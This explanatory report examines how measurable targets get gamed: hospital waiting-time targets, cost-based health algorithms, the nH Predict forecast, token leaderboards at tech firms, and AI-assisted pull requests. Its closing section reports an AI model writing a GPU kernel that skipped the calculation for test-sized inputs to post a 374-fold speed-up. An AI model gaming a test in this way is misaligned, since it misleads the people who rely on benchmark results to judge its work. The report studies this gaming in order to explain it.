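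Their estimate depends on two assumptions. The first is that the target did not affect people who left within three hours. The researchers found that newly arrived patients waited longer when many others were close to the limit, but only if the new arrivals were themselves likely to stay more than three hours. The second is that the patients whom staff hurried were typical of those who would have stayed past four hours. If staff had hurried the healthier ones, the target would appear to save lives when it had only changed which patients left within four hours. The hurried patients were of typical age and had slightly worse medical histories, which is reassuring. But the characteristics the researchers could check explain only about 6% of the variation in who dies, and their data would not include a doctor's sense that a patient was not very ill.

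The estimate also covers only the effect of the four-hour limit, with staffing and computer systems held constant. It leaves out any benefit from the staff and software that hospitals added to meet the target, and any harm to patients elsewhere in the hospital.

Other evidence gives partial support. A study of more than 5 million patients in England found one extra death for every 82 patients whose admission was delayed to between six and eight hours after arrival, according to Scimex's *When emergency department wait times exceed 5 hours, more people die*. The study was observational, so some of those patients may have waited longer because their cases were more complicated. Australia began introducing a similar four-hour rule in 2009. Open Forum reports that researchers who followed 16 hospitals there found less crowding but could not determine whether fewer patients died.

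### Why gaming did not cancel the benefit

Harrison's model of Soviet managers, in which a higher target produces both more output and more lying, fits these hospitals fairly well. A department under pressure will use some tricks and speed up some of its work. Time in the department is a proxy for prompt care, which improves the chance of survival for someone with a stroke or a severe infection. Nearly half of the time saved came from a shorter wait before treatment started, and most of the rest came from quicker treatment in the department. Patients received no fewer treatments there and had slightly more tests.

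Even an admission made to meet the target can help some patients. A doctor who is unsure about a patient may prefer to watch her for another two hours, but under the target he has to order another test or send her to a ward, where a specialist may see her sooner. This costs money and makes no difference for most patients, but it may save the lives of the few who have a dangerous condition that nobody has recognised.

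The target could therefore do good because faster care helps patients, whereas heavier sheet steel did nothing for people who needed thin sheet. The tricks could still harm patients, such as those kept waiting in ambulances outside the hospital, even if their time inside was recorded accurately. Gruber and colleagues measured the average effect across England, and some hospitals could have done much worse than average.

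### Mid Staffordshire

Stafford Hospital, run by the Mid Staffordshire trust, became the best-known example. Robert Francis, a barrister, led two inquiries into the care patients received there between 2005 and 2009. He published the report of the second, a public inquiry, in 2013. He described patients left in soiled bedclothes, water placed out of reach, and no help for people who could not feed themselves. In the emergency department, untrained staff decided which patients were most urgent.

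The trust was trying both to save money and to meet its waiting targets. In 2006–07 it set out to save about £10 million, roughly 8% of its turnover, and cut more than 150 posts. It wanted to become a foundation trust, a status that brought more independence and required sound finances. Helene Donnelly, a nurse in the emergency department, told the inquiry that senior nurses had expected staff to falsify times when patients stayed beyond four hours.

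Francis concluded that the trust's leaders had put national waiting targets, balanced finances and foundation status ahead of acceptable care. The board could track all three but had no comparable measure of whether patients were clean, fed and safe. Francis thought it unsafe to infer a number of avoidable deaths from the hospital's mortality statistics, so nobody can compare the harm at Stafford with the lives the target may have saved elsewhere.

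A department with enough nurses can often meet a time limit by organising its work better, but after large cuts, staff may be able to meet it only by skipping work that nobody measures. The four-hour target and the savings target were therefore more dangerous together than either would have been alone. Bevan and Hood had warned in 2006 that a trust with three stars could contain a scandalously poor clinical service, because the ratings covered so little of the quality of treatment.

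### Why full hospitals keep patients waiting

Emergency staff cannot move a patient to a ward if all its beds are full. An empty bed is slack, meaning spare capacity that absorbs surprises. It looks inefficient in normal times because the hospital pays for the bed and its nurses whether or not anyone is using them.

The simplest model of a queue has one server, people who arrive at random, and service times that vary at random. Utilisation, written *u*, is the share of time that the server is busy. A new arrival finds *L* people in the system on average, waits one average service time for each of them, and then takes one herself. She is there for *L* + 1 service times. On average *u* people arrive during each service time, so *u*(*L* + 1) people arrive behind her before she leaves. If the queue is neither growing nor shrinking over time, she leaves behind as many people as she found. Therefore

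*L* = *u*(*L* + 1), which gives *L* = *u*/(1 − *u*).

This is also her mean wait, measured in service times. It is 4 at 80% utilisation, 9 at 90% and 19 at 95%. Going from 90% to 95% gives the server about 6% more work but more than doubles the wait. The server cannot recover the time lost in chance gaps between arrivals, and a busy server has little spare time to clear the backlog after a rush.

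The single-server formula greatly overstates waits in a hospital, because a hospital has many beds. With an average stay of 8.1 days and 92% of beds full, it would give a wait of about 93 days. The standard formula for many servers is more realistic. For 100 interchangeable beds with the same average stay, it gives a mean wait for a bed of about one hour at 85% occupancy, between seven and eight hours at 92%, and about 20 hours at 95%.

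Real waits differ from these figures for several reasons. A hospital can't put an adult on a children's ward or someone with an infectious illness next to a patient recovering from surgery, so its beds are split into smaller groups, which makes waits longer. Arrivals also follow patterns, with more illness in winter. But staff respond to a full hospital by postponing operations, sending people home earlier or treating them in corridors. The model is useful mainly for showing how quickly waits grow as the last few beds fill.

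The Royal College of Emergency Medicine, which represents emergency doctors, considers 85% bed occupancy a level that supports safety and the four-hour target. The National Audit Office's *Managing the flow of patients through hospital from A&E* (2026) puts average occupancy of general and acute beds in England at 92% in 2025–26, up from 87%. By September 2026, 94.9% of adult acute beds were occupied, according to NHS England's *Ominous signs of winter pressure growing* (2026).

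In April 2026, patients who were well enough to leave accounted for 14.7% of the days that patients spent in hospital beds. They often stayed because of delays in arranging their discharge. If a hospital at 92% occupancy could send all these patients home on time, and nobody else took their beds, its occupancy would fall to about 78%.

A shortage of free beds also helps to explain why extra staff have done less than ministers hoped. The number of hospital doctors rose by 34% between March 2021 and March 2025, but emergency waits did not improve proportionately. The National Audit Office thinks full beds and delayed discharges may be among the reasons. With an extra doctor, an emergency department can decide sooner that a patient needs a bed, but the patient still has to wait until one is free.

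The target may have made this problem slightly worse. A patient admitted to stop the clock takes up a bed, at least briefly, so someone else may wait longer. Gruber and colleagues' method would miss much of this effect, because the patients it compares were all in hospitals already affected by any crowding the target caused.

### The target in 2026

England last met the 95% standard for a full year in 2013–14. Performance fell to 70.8% in 2022–23, and NHS England, which runs the health service, planned to abolish the target. Black (2022), in *Long delays to admission in emergency departments cause higher mortality*, argued that the evidence on deaths was a reason to keep it. The 95% standard formally remains in force, but since 2023 NHS England has also set lower interim goals, the latest being an average of 85% in 2028–29.

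In 2025–26 hospitals met the four-hour limit for 74.9% of patients. They reached 77.1% in March 2026, just short of that month's goal of 78%, although waits tend to be shorter in March than in midwinter. By September the figure was 74.4%, down from 75.0% in August, according to LBC's *NHS waiting list hits 7.37million despite record treatment levels*.

The four-hour target gives staff less reason to help a patient once she has passed the limit, because a five-hour stay and a fifteen-hour stay count as the same failure. This matters more now that about 10% of patients spend at least 12 hours in the department, up from around 3% before the pandemic. In 2025 NHS England set a separate target that no more than 10% of visits should last that long, and hospitals met it in 2025–26.

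The national percentage also combines major emergency departments, which dealt with 60.9% of their patients within four hours in 2025–26, with minor-injury centres, which managed about 97%. If the mix of patients and the performance of the minor-injury centres stayed the same, the major departments would have to reach about 77% for England to reach 85%. The national percentage can also rise without anyone waiting less. If the minor-injury centres took two million extra visits and dealt with them as quickly as they do now, it would rise from 74.9% to about 76.4%.

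## Health-care algorithms that used cost and length of stay

England's waiting times recorded past events, but American hospitals and insurers also manage patients using software predictions, such as what a patient will cost next year or how many days she will need in a nursing facility. Software that picked patients for extra care predicted their costs, which turned out to be the wrong thing to predict. The dispute over software that forecasts nursing stays is about how staff used the forecasts.

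### Cost as a stand-in for need

Many US health systems run programmes that give a higher level of care to patients with complex illnesses. Places are limited, so they want to find the patients who would benefit most. Software gives every patient a risk score, and the health systems offer places to those with high scores.

To build such a score, programmers need a label, which is the outcome in past records that a model learns to predict. Databases don't record need directly, so programmers often chose future health-care costs instead, because sick people generally use more care. Insurers also record every payment in the same unit, whereas evidence of illness is scattered across diagnoses, test results and doctors' notes. And a health system that hopes to save money has the most to gain from patients whose care is about to become expensive.

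But a patient's costs depend on how much care she gets as well as on how ill she is. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* explains that white people in the United States are more likely to seek treatment than equally sick people from racial minorities, so they have higher costs.

As an invented example, suppose White patients receive $1,000 of care a year for each chronic condition they have, and Black patients receive $750. The programme takes everyone with a predicted cost of at least $6,000 a year. A White patient then qualifies with six conditions but a Black patient needs eight, even if the model predicts every patient's cost exactly.

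More data can make the selection worse. If the two groups are equally large and the model is given only the number of conditions, it predicts about $875 per condition for everyone, and patients of both races qualify with seven conditions. If programmers then add postcodes that reveal who has poor access to care, the model predicts cost more accurately, but its ranking of patients by need becomes less fair.

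### The 2019 study

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used commercial product for this fault. According to slides on the study in SCAN Health Plan's *Dissecting algorithmic bias*, the product reaches 70 million US patients a year, and all such software reaches 150 to 200 million.

The researchers compared the health of Black and White patients who had the same score. At any given score, Black patients had more active chronic conditions and more signs of uncontrolled illness. If the score measured need, the two groups should have been equally ill. The software predicted costs equally well for both groups, so a developer who tested only its cost predictions would have found nothing wrong.

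Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that correcting the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. This means that about 29 of every 100 places would have gone to different people.

The study covered one algorithm at one academic medical centre, and the researchers cautioned that other systems might differ, as *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* notes. The size of the gap may well vary, but the cause they identified will have some effect wherever a score predicts cost and patients have unequal access to care. The study may have understated the gap, because someone who rarely sees a doctor has fewer recorded diagnoses as well as lower bills.

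The researchers later built a fairer and more accurate version of the algorithm by replacing total cost with a more direct measure of medical need. When the algorithm used total cost, the health system gave some of its limited places to people who needed them less, so it did not have to give up efficiency to be fairer.

This case is now well known, and researchers have built routine checks around it. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* has evaluators check whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* tests a method for comparing possible labels on a small sample. Its trial compared total costs, avoidable costs and active chronic conditions as labels, using a racially balanced sample of 1,024 patients, or 3% of the available data.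 Developers can therefore look for the problem before training a full model, but they still need some record of patients' health to compare with their bills, which a company that holds only billing data may not have.

### How a forecast becomes a target

Most Americans eligible for Medicare, the federal insurance programme for people aged 65 and over, now choose a private version called Medicare Advantage. The government pays the insurer a fixed amount per member, so the insurer gains when members use less care. Care after a hospital stay is an obvious place to save. An average stay in a skilled nursing facility cost traditional Medicare about $14,650 in 2022, compared with about $1,907 for 30 days of home visits, according to *Refusal of Recovery* (U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, 2024).

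naviHealth manages this care for several insurers. UnitedHealth Group, the parent of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, bought the company in 2020 and renamed it Home & Community Care in 2024, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. naviHealth's software, nH Predict, compares a new patient with about six million others and forecasts how many days of care the patient will need. Senate investigators obtained one forecast, which predicted 16.6 days for a patient who entered a nursing facility on 3 June 2019, based on "similar patients". The patient's lawyer said that naviHealth denied further coverage on the 17th day.

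Suppose five similar patients need 10, 12, 14, 17 and 30 days of care. The average is 16.6 days, which is useful for planning beds for hundreds of patients. But if an insurer uses it to decide when to stop paying, the fifth patient will lose coverage about 13 days too early.

The health news site STAT published a series on nH Predict in 2023. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, STAT reporters Casey Ross and Bob Herman found internal documents in which managers set clinical employees a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the software projected. Staff who missed the goal risked discipline, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, which is critical of the industry.

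For a 16.6-day forecast, 1% is four hours. If managers applied the goal to an employee's whole caseload instead of to each stay, she could let one patient stay two weeks longer than forecast only if her other patients left a total of about two weeks early.

A goal like this also means the forecast can't be checked against actual stays, since they match partly because staff made them match. Retraining the software on those stays could make its forecasts keep falling even though nobody is recovering any faster. In the example, suppose that patients who recover early still go home early, and the insurer stops paying for everyone else on day 17. The average stay falls from 16.6 days to 14. Software trained on the new records would forecast 14 days for the next five patients, and stopping payment then would reduce the average to 12.8. Nothing public shows that naviHealth retrained its software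 this way.

Length of stay is an imperfect label too. Medicare patients start paying part of the cost after 20 days in a nursing facility, so some of the past patients probably left because of the bill.

### Denied requests and overturned denials

The Senate subcommittee's Democratic majority staff wrote the report after reviewing more than 280,000 pages from UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS. They obtained figures on prior authorisation, in which an insurer decides in advance whether to cover a treatment. UnitedHealthcare's initial denial rates changed as follows.

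| Requests | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| All types of care | 7.3% | 7.6% |
| All care after a hospital stay | 8.7% | 22.7% |
| Skilled nursing facilities only | 1.4% | 12.6% |

Only the overall rate was public. It hardly moved, because care after a hospital stay accounts for a small share of all requests.

The steepest rise came as naviHealth took over these decisions, and 2022 was its first full year in charge. But the figures cover requests for admission, while the main complaint about nH Predict is that insurers used it to cut stays short. A 2022 presentation does describe a naviHealth employee using nH Predict "to determine optimal" placement for a patient still in hospital. UnitedHealthcare told the investigators that the presentation was wrong if it meant that the software made admission decisions.

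UnitedHealthcare was also testing other software. According to minutes from 2021, one model made reviews faster and increased denials. The company said denials rose because the model found evidence that earlier reviewers had missed. This may be true, but we can't tell from a higher denial rate whether the extra denials were right. The Senate staff acknowledged that they could not separate the effects of software and human judgement, but they found the figures troubling either way.

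The documents from CVS are more explicit about money. The company tested a model built to "Maximize Approvals" and found that it threatened profits by approving too many requests that the company thought should be denied. In 2022 CVS also shelved a plan to require fewer prior authorisations because the lost savings were "too large to move forward".

In *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) examined requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities in June 2024. The 19 insurers in the review covered about 86% of Medicare Advantage members, according to PALTmed's *OIG report finds Medicare Advantage plans overturned 95% appealed SNF admission denials* (2026). naviHealth handled half of the requests and denied 14% of them. Insurers that processed requests themselves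 denied 11%, and other contractors denied 9%. Insurers reversed 97% of the naviHealth denials that patients appealed.

The 97% reversal rate covers only denials that were appealed, so it doesn't show how many of all the denials were wrong. Across all the insurers, patients and their doctors appealed only 18% of denials. At that rate, 1,000 requests to naviHealth would lead to 140 denials, about 25 appeals and 24 reversals. Nobody would re-examine the other 115 denials. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, and some may win because they send in missing paperwork. An earlier audit by the inspector general avoided this problem by examining a sample of requests that insurers had denied in 2019. It found that 13% of them should have been approved under Medicare's rules. That audit covered many kinds of care and several insurers, so it doesn't give naviHealth's error rate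 either. But the reversals do show that naviHealth denied some requests that the insurers themselves later approved.

### The case against UnitedHealth

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, fractured his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation. His family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. In Estate of Gene B. Lokken's *Plaintiffs' Class Action Complaint* (2023), his family and another family accuse UnitedHealth of using AI "in place of real medical professionals" to wrongfully deny care. They allege that the company knew the software had a 90% error rate but counted on only about 0.2% of patients to appeal. The 90% is the share of challenged denials that were later reversed, so it has the same weakness as the 97% figure.

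UnitedHealth denies the central claim. A naviHealth spokesman told CBS News, in *UnitedHealth uses faulty AI to deny elderly patients medically necessary coverage*, that nH Predict was a guide to the care a patient might need and that staff did not use it to decide coverage. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) says that about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, can approve care but not deny it. It says that coordinators who can't tell whether care is medically necessary refer the case to one of about 122 doctors for individual review.

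Even if this is true, the forecast could still have affected denials, because coordinators choose which cases the doctors see. On day 17, a coordinator with a goal of staying close to the forecast has a reason to refer a patient she would otherwise have approved for another week. The doctor might judge every case honestly and still issue more denials, because she would see more borderline cases. Whether this happened is not yet known.

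The lawsuit might never test whether the forecasts were accurate. In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed several legal claims because federal law overrode them, but allowed the families to argue that UnitedHealth had broken its contracts. Its policy documents promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would decide claims, so a trial would examine who or what made the decisions. The families want damages partly for premiums that they say were too high for the service they received. In August 2026 UnitedHealth sought to add a defence based on the "filed-rate" doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices that companies have filed with a regulator. *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (Estate of Gene B. Lokken, 2026) argued that it was too late to add this defence.

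The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) requires UnitedHealth to give the families much of the evidence they wanted, including documents about the purpose of nH Predict, the savings the company expected from buying naviHealth to manage this care, and the work of its internal AI Review Board. UnitedHealth does not have to hand over the software's data, rules or source code. The magistrate judge did not rule on whether the company used nH Predict to decide coverage.

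The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gives the families until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to let them represent other members. The case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027.

Under tighter rules in force since January 2024, a Medicare Advantage insurer may refuse care in a nursing facility only if the patient does not meet traditional Medicare's criteria for it. Those criteria do not include an average based on other patients' stays. The inspector general's figures come from five months after the rules took effect, when insurers were still denying care that they then approved on appeal. Medicare's administrators have neither clearly accepted nor rejected the inspector general's recommendations, which include finding out why insurers reverse so many denials.

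### A wrong label and a misused forecast

The cost algorithm did what its developers had trained it to do. Hospital staff could use it as intended and still pass over sicker patients, although a doctor who knew a patient well might question a low score. Changing the label the algorithm was trained to predict largely fixed the problem, with no change in how staff used the score.

A better label alone would not prevent the harm the families allege. Even if nH Predict forecast the average stay perfectly, some patients would need longer, and a goal of matching the forecast would push staff to end their care too soon. If UnitedHealth is right that coordinators use the forecast only for planning, even a fairly inaccurate forecast may do little harm.

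Investigators therefore need different evidence in each case. Obermeyer and colleagues could find the fault in the cost algorithm by comparing scores with medical records. Investigators need records of how managers evaluated, paid and disciplined the coordinators to learn whether nH Predict's forecast became a target. The court has ordered UnitedHealth to hand over those records, dating back to November 2017.

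## Counting tokens and code in companies that adopt AI

naviHealth's managers reportedly judged staff by how closely patients' stays matched a forecast. In 2026 several technology companies tracked something even easier to count, the amount of AI each employee used, and some employees ran AI on pointless tasks to push their numbers up. Other companies set targets for the code that engineers produced with AI. One of these doubled its count without obvious cheating, but it is still unclear how much more useful software it got.

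### What managers count

A token is a piece of text that an AI model reads or writes, about four characters long by OpenAI's estimate. AI companies charge business customers by the token, so each use of a model leaves a record. Summarising a meeting may take a few hundred tokens, while writing a new software feature may take tens of thousands, according to The Indian Express' *Tech workers maxed out their AI use*.

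A pull request is a set of changes to a program that a developer submits for colleagues to check. If they approve, someone merges the changes into the main version. A pull request that fixes a spelling mistake counts the same as one that adds a major feature.

Managers can easily count the tokens each engineer uses and the code each one produces, while the value of a program may take months to show. Rob May, whose company Neurometric helps firms use AI, told The Indian Express that chief executives who did not know how to measure employees' skill with AI had simply asked who used the most tokens.

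*A 50-year-old economics law* (Lopopolo, 2026) recounts a similar, earlier mistake by software managers, who for decades measured programmers by lines of code despite repeated warnings that this rewarded long-winded programs. Suppose one programmer solves a problem in 200 lines and another solves it in 50. By this measure, the first did four times as much work, though the second program is probably easier to read and repair. A programmer who deletes 100 useless lines would score minus 100.

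Token counts have a more basic fault, which is that they measure what a programmer uses, whereas lines of code are something she produces. If she does the same job with twice as many tokens, she has become less efficient, but she rises in a ranking by tokens used.

### The leaderboards of 2026

On 6 April 2026 the technology news site The Information reported that a Meta employee had built a leaderboard of AI use. According to *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* (Munis, 2026), the leaderboard covered more than 85,000 employees, listed the top 250 and gave them titles such as "Token Legend". Munis also reports that employees had used over 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, and that the top user had averaged 281 billion. The Decoder's *Meta employees compete for token consumption on an internal AI leaderboard* cites The Information's report that some employees left AI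 agents running for hours to raise their totals.

Nobody outside Meta knows what this cost. Munis prices the top user's tokens at more than $1.4 million, at $5 per million tokens. At that rate, the whole company's use would come to about $300 million. Gergely, in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, puts the company's total at $900 million at list prices but thinks Meta's discounts could bring it nearer to $100 million.

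The leaderboard went offline two days after the news broke. According to a message on the page, it was taken down because its data had been shared outside the company. Meta told Fortune that the employee had taken it down by choice, not at the company's request.

Gergely also interviewed engineers at several companies. One at Microsoft, who was fairly new and worried about job security, admitted asking AI questions that the company's documentation already answered, and having it build features only to throw them away. The engineer did this to avoid appearing to use too little AI. An engineer at Salesforce described a tool that showed a minimum expected spend of $170 on two AI products. Staff could look up what their colleagues spent, and many aimed slightly above the average. If everyone aimed 5% above last month's average, spending would rise by about 80% in a year without anyone getting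 more done. With only a few anonymous accounts, it is unclear how many people inflate their numbers in these ways.

On 12 May, the Financial Times reported that Amazon staff were using an internal tool called MeshClaw to run unnecessary tasks. Amazon had set a goal for more than 80% of its developers to use AI each week and had begun tracking token use on internal leaderboards, according to The Decoder's *"Tokenmaxxing" spreads at Amazon as employees game internal AI leaderboards*. Officially, the counts did not affect performance reviews, but one employee told the Financial Times that managers were looking at them.

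On 29 May Amazon shut down KiroRank, a ranking that a group of employees had built. The Financial Times reported that workers had set agents pointless tasks to climb it, and that Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, had asked staff not to use AI "just for the sake of using AI". 404 Media spoke to employees who admitted cheating, including one who cheated after managers complained that the employee wasn't using AI enough.

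Amazon told staff that the ranking had achieved its aim of encouraging AI use. A spokesperson told 404 Media that KiroRank was an unapproved trial version, "never intended to promote the use of AI for usage's sake". Tech Newsday's *Amazon shuts down internal AI leaderboard* reports that Amazon also said it neither requires teams to use AI nor treats usage as a measure of performance. This could be true even with the 80% goal, which doesn't formally require any individual to use AI. But a manager whose team is at 60% will probably ask the other 40% why they aren't using it.

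### From using more to using less

By summer many companies were trying to cut their token use. Uber said in May that it had spent its projected AI budget for the year in four months. Its chief operating officer, Andrew Macdonald, said on a podcast that he could not yet link AI use directly to useful features. Meta warned employees of coming limits after an "exponential increase" in costs, and Walmart set limits. The Indian Express notes that The Information and Bloomberg first reported these limits. Business Standard's *Beyond tokenmaxxing* cites reports by 404 Media and ITPro that Microsoft told engineers in August to focus on results for customers and the business.

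In the Los Angeles Times' *Workplaces look for cheaper AI as ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades as a corporate fad* (2026), Bain consultant Jue Wang gave the example of a company that spends $200 a month on AI for each of 20,000 developers, or $4 million a month in total. She said her clients' token costs had been doubling almost every other month. Many users chose the most capable models for everything, even emails, so companies began looking for software that sends easy requests to cheaper models.

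Tokens cost money, so using fewer of them for the same work is a saving. But a fixed cap can block useful work as well as waste. If an engineer could save two days of work with $500 of tokens, a $200 cap would probably cost the company more than it saved. Databricks, a data software company, still gave its engineers an unlimited budget in June, according to The Next Web's *The tokenmaxxing era is over. Now companies are ‘tokenminimizing’*. Salesforce has switched to counting "agentic work units", which are supposed to measure output. If these are tasks that agents finish, staff could raise the count by giving agents pointless tasks.

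### A company that tried to double its pull requests

Asking engineers whether AI helps them is not a reliable alternative. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, ran a randomised trial of early-2025 AI tools with experienced open-source developers. The developers believed that AI had made them faster, but it had made them 19% slower. The tools and how people use them have changed a great deal since then.

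*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, and chose merged pull requests per engineer per month as the measure. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, and include logs of who used AI tools and how much.

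Early adopters had been more productive before they used AI, so comparing them with other developers would have been misleading. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after adoption, and adjusted for the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Suppose an adopter goes from 20 pull requests a month to 26 while those colleagues go from 20 to 22. The adopter's output has grown by a factor of 1.3 and the colleagues' by a factor of 1.1, so the estimated gain from AI is about 18% (1.3/1.1 ≈ 1.18).

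Pull requests per active developer rose 109%, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. He et al. attribute a smaller increase to AI, about 46% in their main estimate, because output across the company was also rising. Two stricter methods gave increases of only 14% and 18%, and neither was statistically clear. The researchers think these methods wrongly count some of AI's effect as part of the general trend. AI probably raised the number of pull requests, but the size of the effect is much less certain.

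Engineers could have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, but the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain. The gain also came mainly after each developer started using AI, with little change when the company announced the target. These findings are good evidence against splitting but weaker evidence of more useful work, because AI makes extra lines easy to produce. Bug fixes grew faster than features, and the researchers could not tell whether engineers were fixing old faults or new ones that AI had introduced.

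The company's pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier volume, while the number of human reviewers rose only 1.5 times. The share that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Multiplying these percentages by the growing total gives roughly the following numbers.

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
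| Reviewed by a human | 89 | 211 |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | 39 | 65 |
| Not reviewed by any human | 11 | 99 |

People were therefore reviewing more than twice as many changes as before, but about nine times as many changes had no human review. By the end, AI reviewers covered about 84% of pull requests. The target counted only merged pull requests, so managers watching it would not have seen this shift.

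So far the company's records show no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that people merged fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues regard as essentially flat, and the share that undid earlier changes fell slightly. But a stable merge rate is weaker evidence of quality when reviewers are approving more changes without comment. Neither figure would reveal code that works today but becomes hard to maintain in two years.

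Open-source projects show a milder version of the same problem. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines code from 224 organisations that work on AI. Humans reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, and the share was typically about eight percentage points lower for those that did. The difference disappears when the analysis is weighted by contributor, so a small number of very active contributors probably account for most of the gap.

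The extra pull requests were also expensive. Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending on the AI tool Claude Code rose about 20-fold, from $42 to $856 per developer, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7-fold. Spending on the tool per pull request therefore rose more than tenfold. But $856 is small next to an engineer's monthly pay, so the spending may have been worthwhile for the company if the extra changes were useful.

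### Why much more code can mean few more releases

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, tracked code changes further towards users. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier, when fewer people used AI. They then counted output at several stages, from lines of code, through commits (small groups of changes that a developer saves together), to releases (finished versions packaged for use).

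The table shows output after developers adopted three kinds of tool: autocomplete, agents that work alongside them, and agents that work on their own.

| Output | Compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

This fits with the near-doubling that He and colleagues found, because their company's target only counted work up to pull requests. After that stage, people still have to check the changes, decide what to include and prepare a release. If AI speeds up only the writing of code, unfinished work builds up at these later steps.

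Demirer and colleagues estimate how easily AI's output can replace human effort in the later stages. Their figure, an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, means that it replaces it poorly. For a simple illustration, let *X* be the supply of code changes and *H* the human effort that goes into checking and releasing them. Both start at 1 and have equal weight:

output = (½*X*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

The power of −3 comes from the elasticity, since 1 − 1/0.25 = −3. If *X* rises to 2.5 and *H* stays at 1, output rises to only 1.23. An unlimited supply of code could not raise it above 1.26. But if *X* is 2.5 and people put 10% more effort into checking and releasing, output reaches 1.35. Under these assumptions, a company with plenty of AI-written code would gain more from a few extra reviewers than from more code.

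The company that He and colleagues studied had AI do much of the reviewing instead. This may be how the company kept merging so many changes, but it is a good solution only if the AI reviewers catch the problems that people would have caught.

The number of releases is a proxy too. Developers produced 2.5 times as many pull requests but only 1.3 times as many releases, so each release may have contained more improvements. To get closer to what users received, Demirer and colleagues examined four large app marketplaces. More new apps appeared overall, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. Many of the extra apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them. The data also leave out software that companies build for their own use and improvements to established apps, where AI may have helped more.

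### When counting use helps

There is a reasonable case for tracking how much AI people use, at least for a while. In *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’*, Roytburg (2026) reports that Gil Luria, an analyst at the brokerage D.A. Davidson, called Amazon's reported token ranking unhealthy but added that most people won't try something new without an incentive. He et al. found some support for this. In their main estimate, output rose by about 12% when a developer first used AI, and most of the gain came later, as the developer used it more. A manager who judged the tools after a month might have given up on them too early.

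The same data do not show that forcing people to use more AI would make them more productive. Good engineers may use more AI because they have more work to do, and pointless prompts teach people little about using it well. In older parts of the company's code, the gain was only about 12% and not statistically clear, compared with 44% in newer parts. A quota that ignored this difference would push engineers to use AI most in the older code, where the gain was smallest.

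How much waste a target causes also depends on its form. An engineer can meet a weekly-use goal like Amazon's with a single request, so gaming it wastes little. A ranking by tokens sets no amount that is enough, because someone else can always use more.

Shopify, an online shopping company, built a token leaderboard in 2025, and its head of engineering, Farhan Thawar, asked the heaviest users what they were doing with AI. An engineer who had used tokens just for show would have found that awkward to answer. The company later renamed the leaderboard a "usage dashboard" to discourage competition, and it cuts off access when someone's spending suddenly jumps. Thawar told Gergely that the cutoffs had caught runaway agents and exposed faults in Shopify's own systems.

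A count of who uses AI becomes less informative once nearly everyone does. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI was writing about 90% of pull requests by April 2026.

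## AI agents asked to make programs run faster

Running time seems a better target than the number of tokens or pull requests, because a program that produces the same output in half the time clearly benefits its users. AI agents also suit this work, because they can write hundreds of versions of a program and time each one. Google says that one such agent has saved it a measurable share of its computing power. But agents have also scored speed-ups of several hundred times with programs that skipped the calculation.

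### A correctness test and a timer

Most of the tests discussed here use kernels, which are small programs for the graphics processing units (GPUs) that train and run AI models. A kernel performs one step of a larger calculation, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. KernelBench, a widely used benchmark, contains 250 tasks. In each one, an AI model receives working code written with PyTorch, a standard software library for AI, and must write a faster replacement.

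The benchmark runs both versions on sample inputs and compares their outputs. If these agree to within a small tolerance, it calculates

speed-up = running time of the original ÷ running time of the replacement.

A speed-up of 2 means the replacement takes half as long as the original. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gave each of seven models five attempts at every task and counted the fastest attempt that passed.

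The correctness test can only catch errors that appear on the chosen inputs. KernelBench used random numbers between 0 and 1. One of its tasks is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest alone. With no negative numbers in the test inputs, a program could pass by returning its input unchanged. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that did this whenever the input was the same size as the test input, and it scored a speed-up of 374. The kernel computed ReLU correctly for inputs of any other size, so a test that varied only the size would not have exposed the problem.

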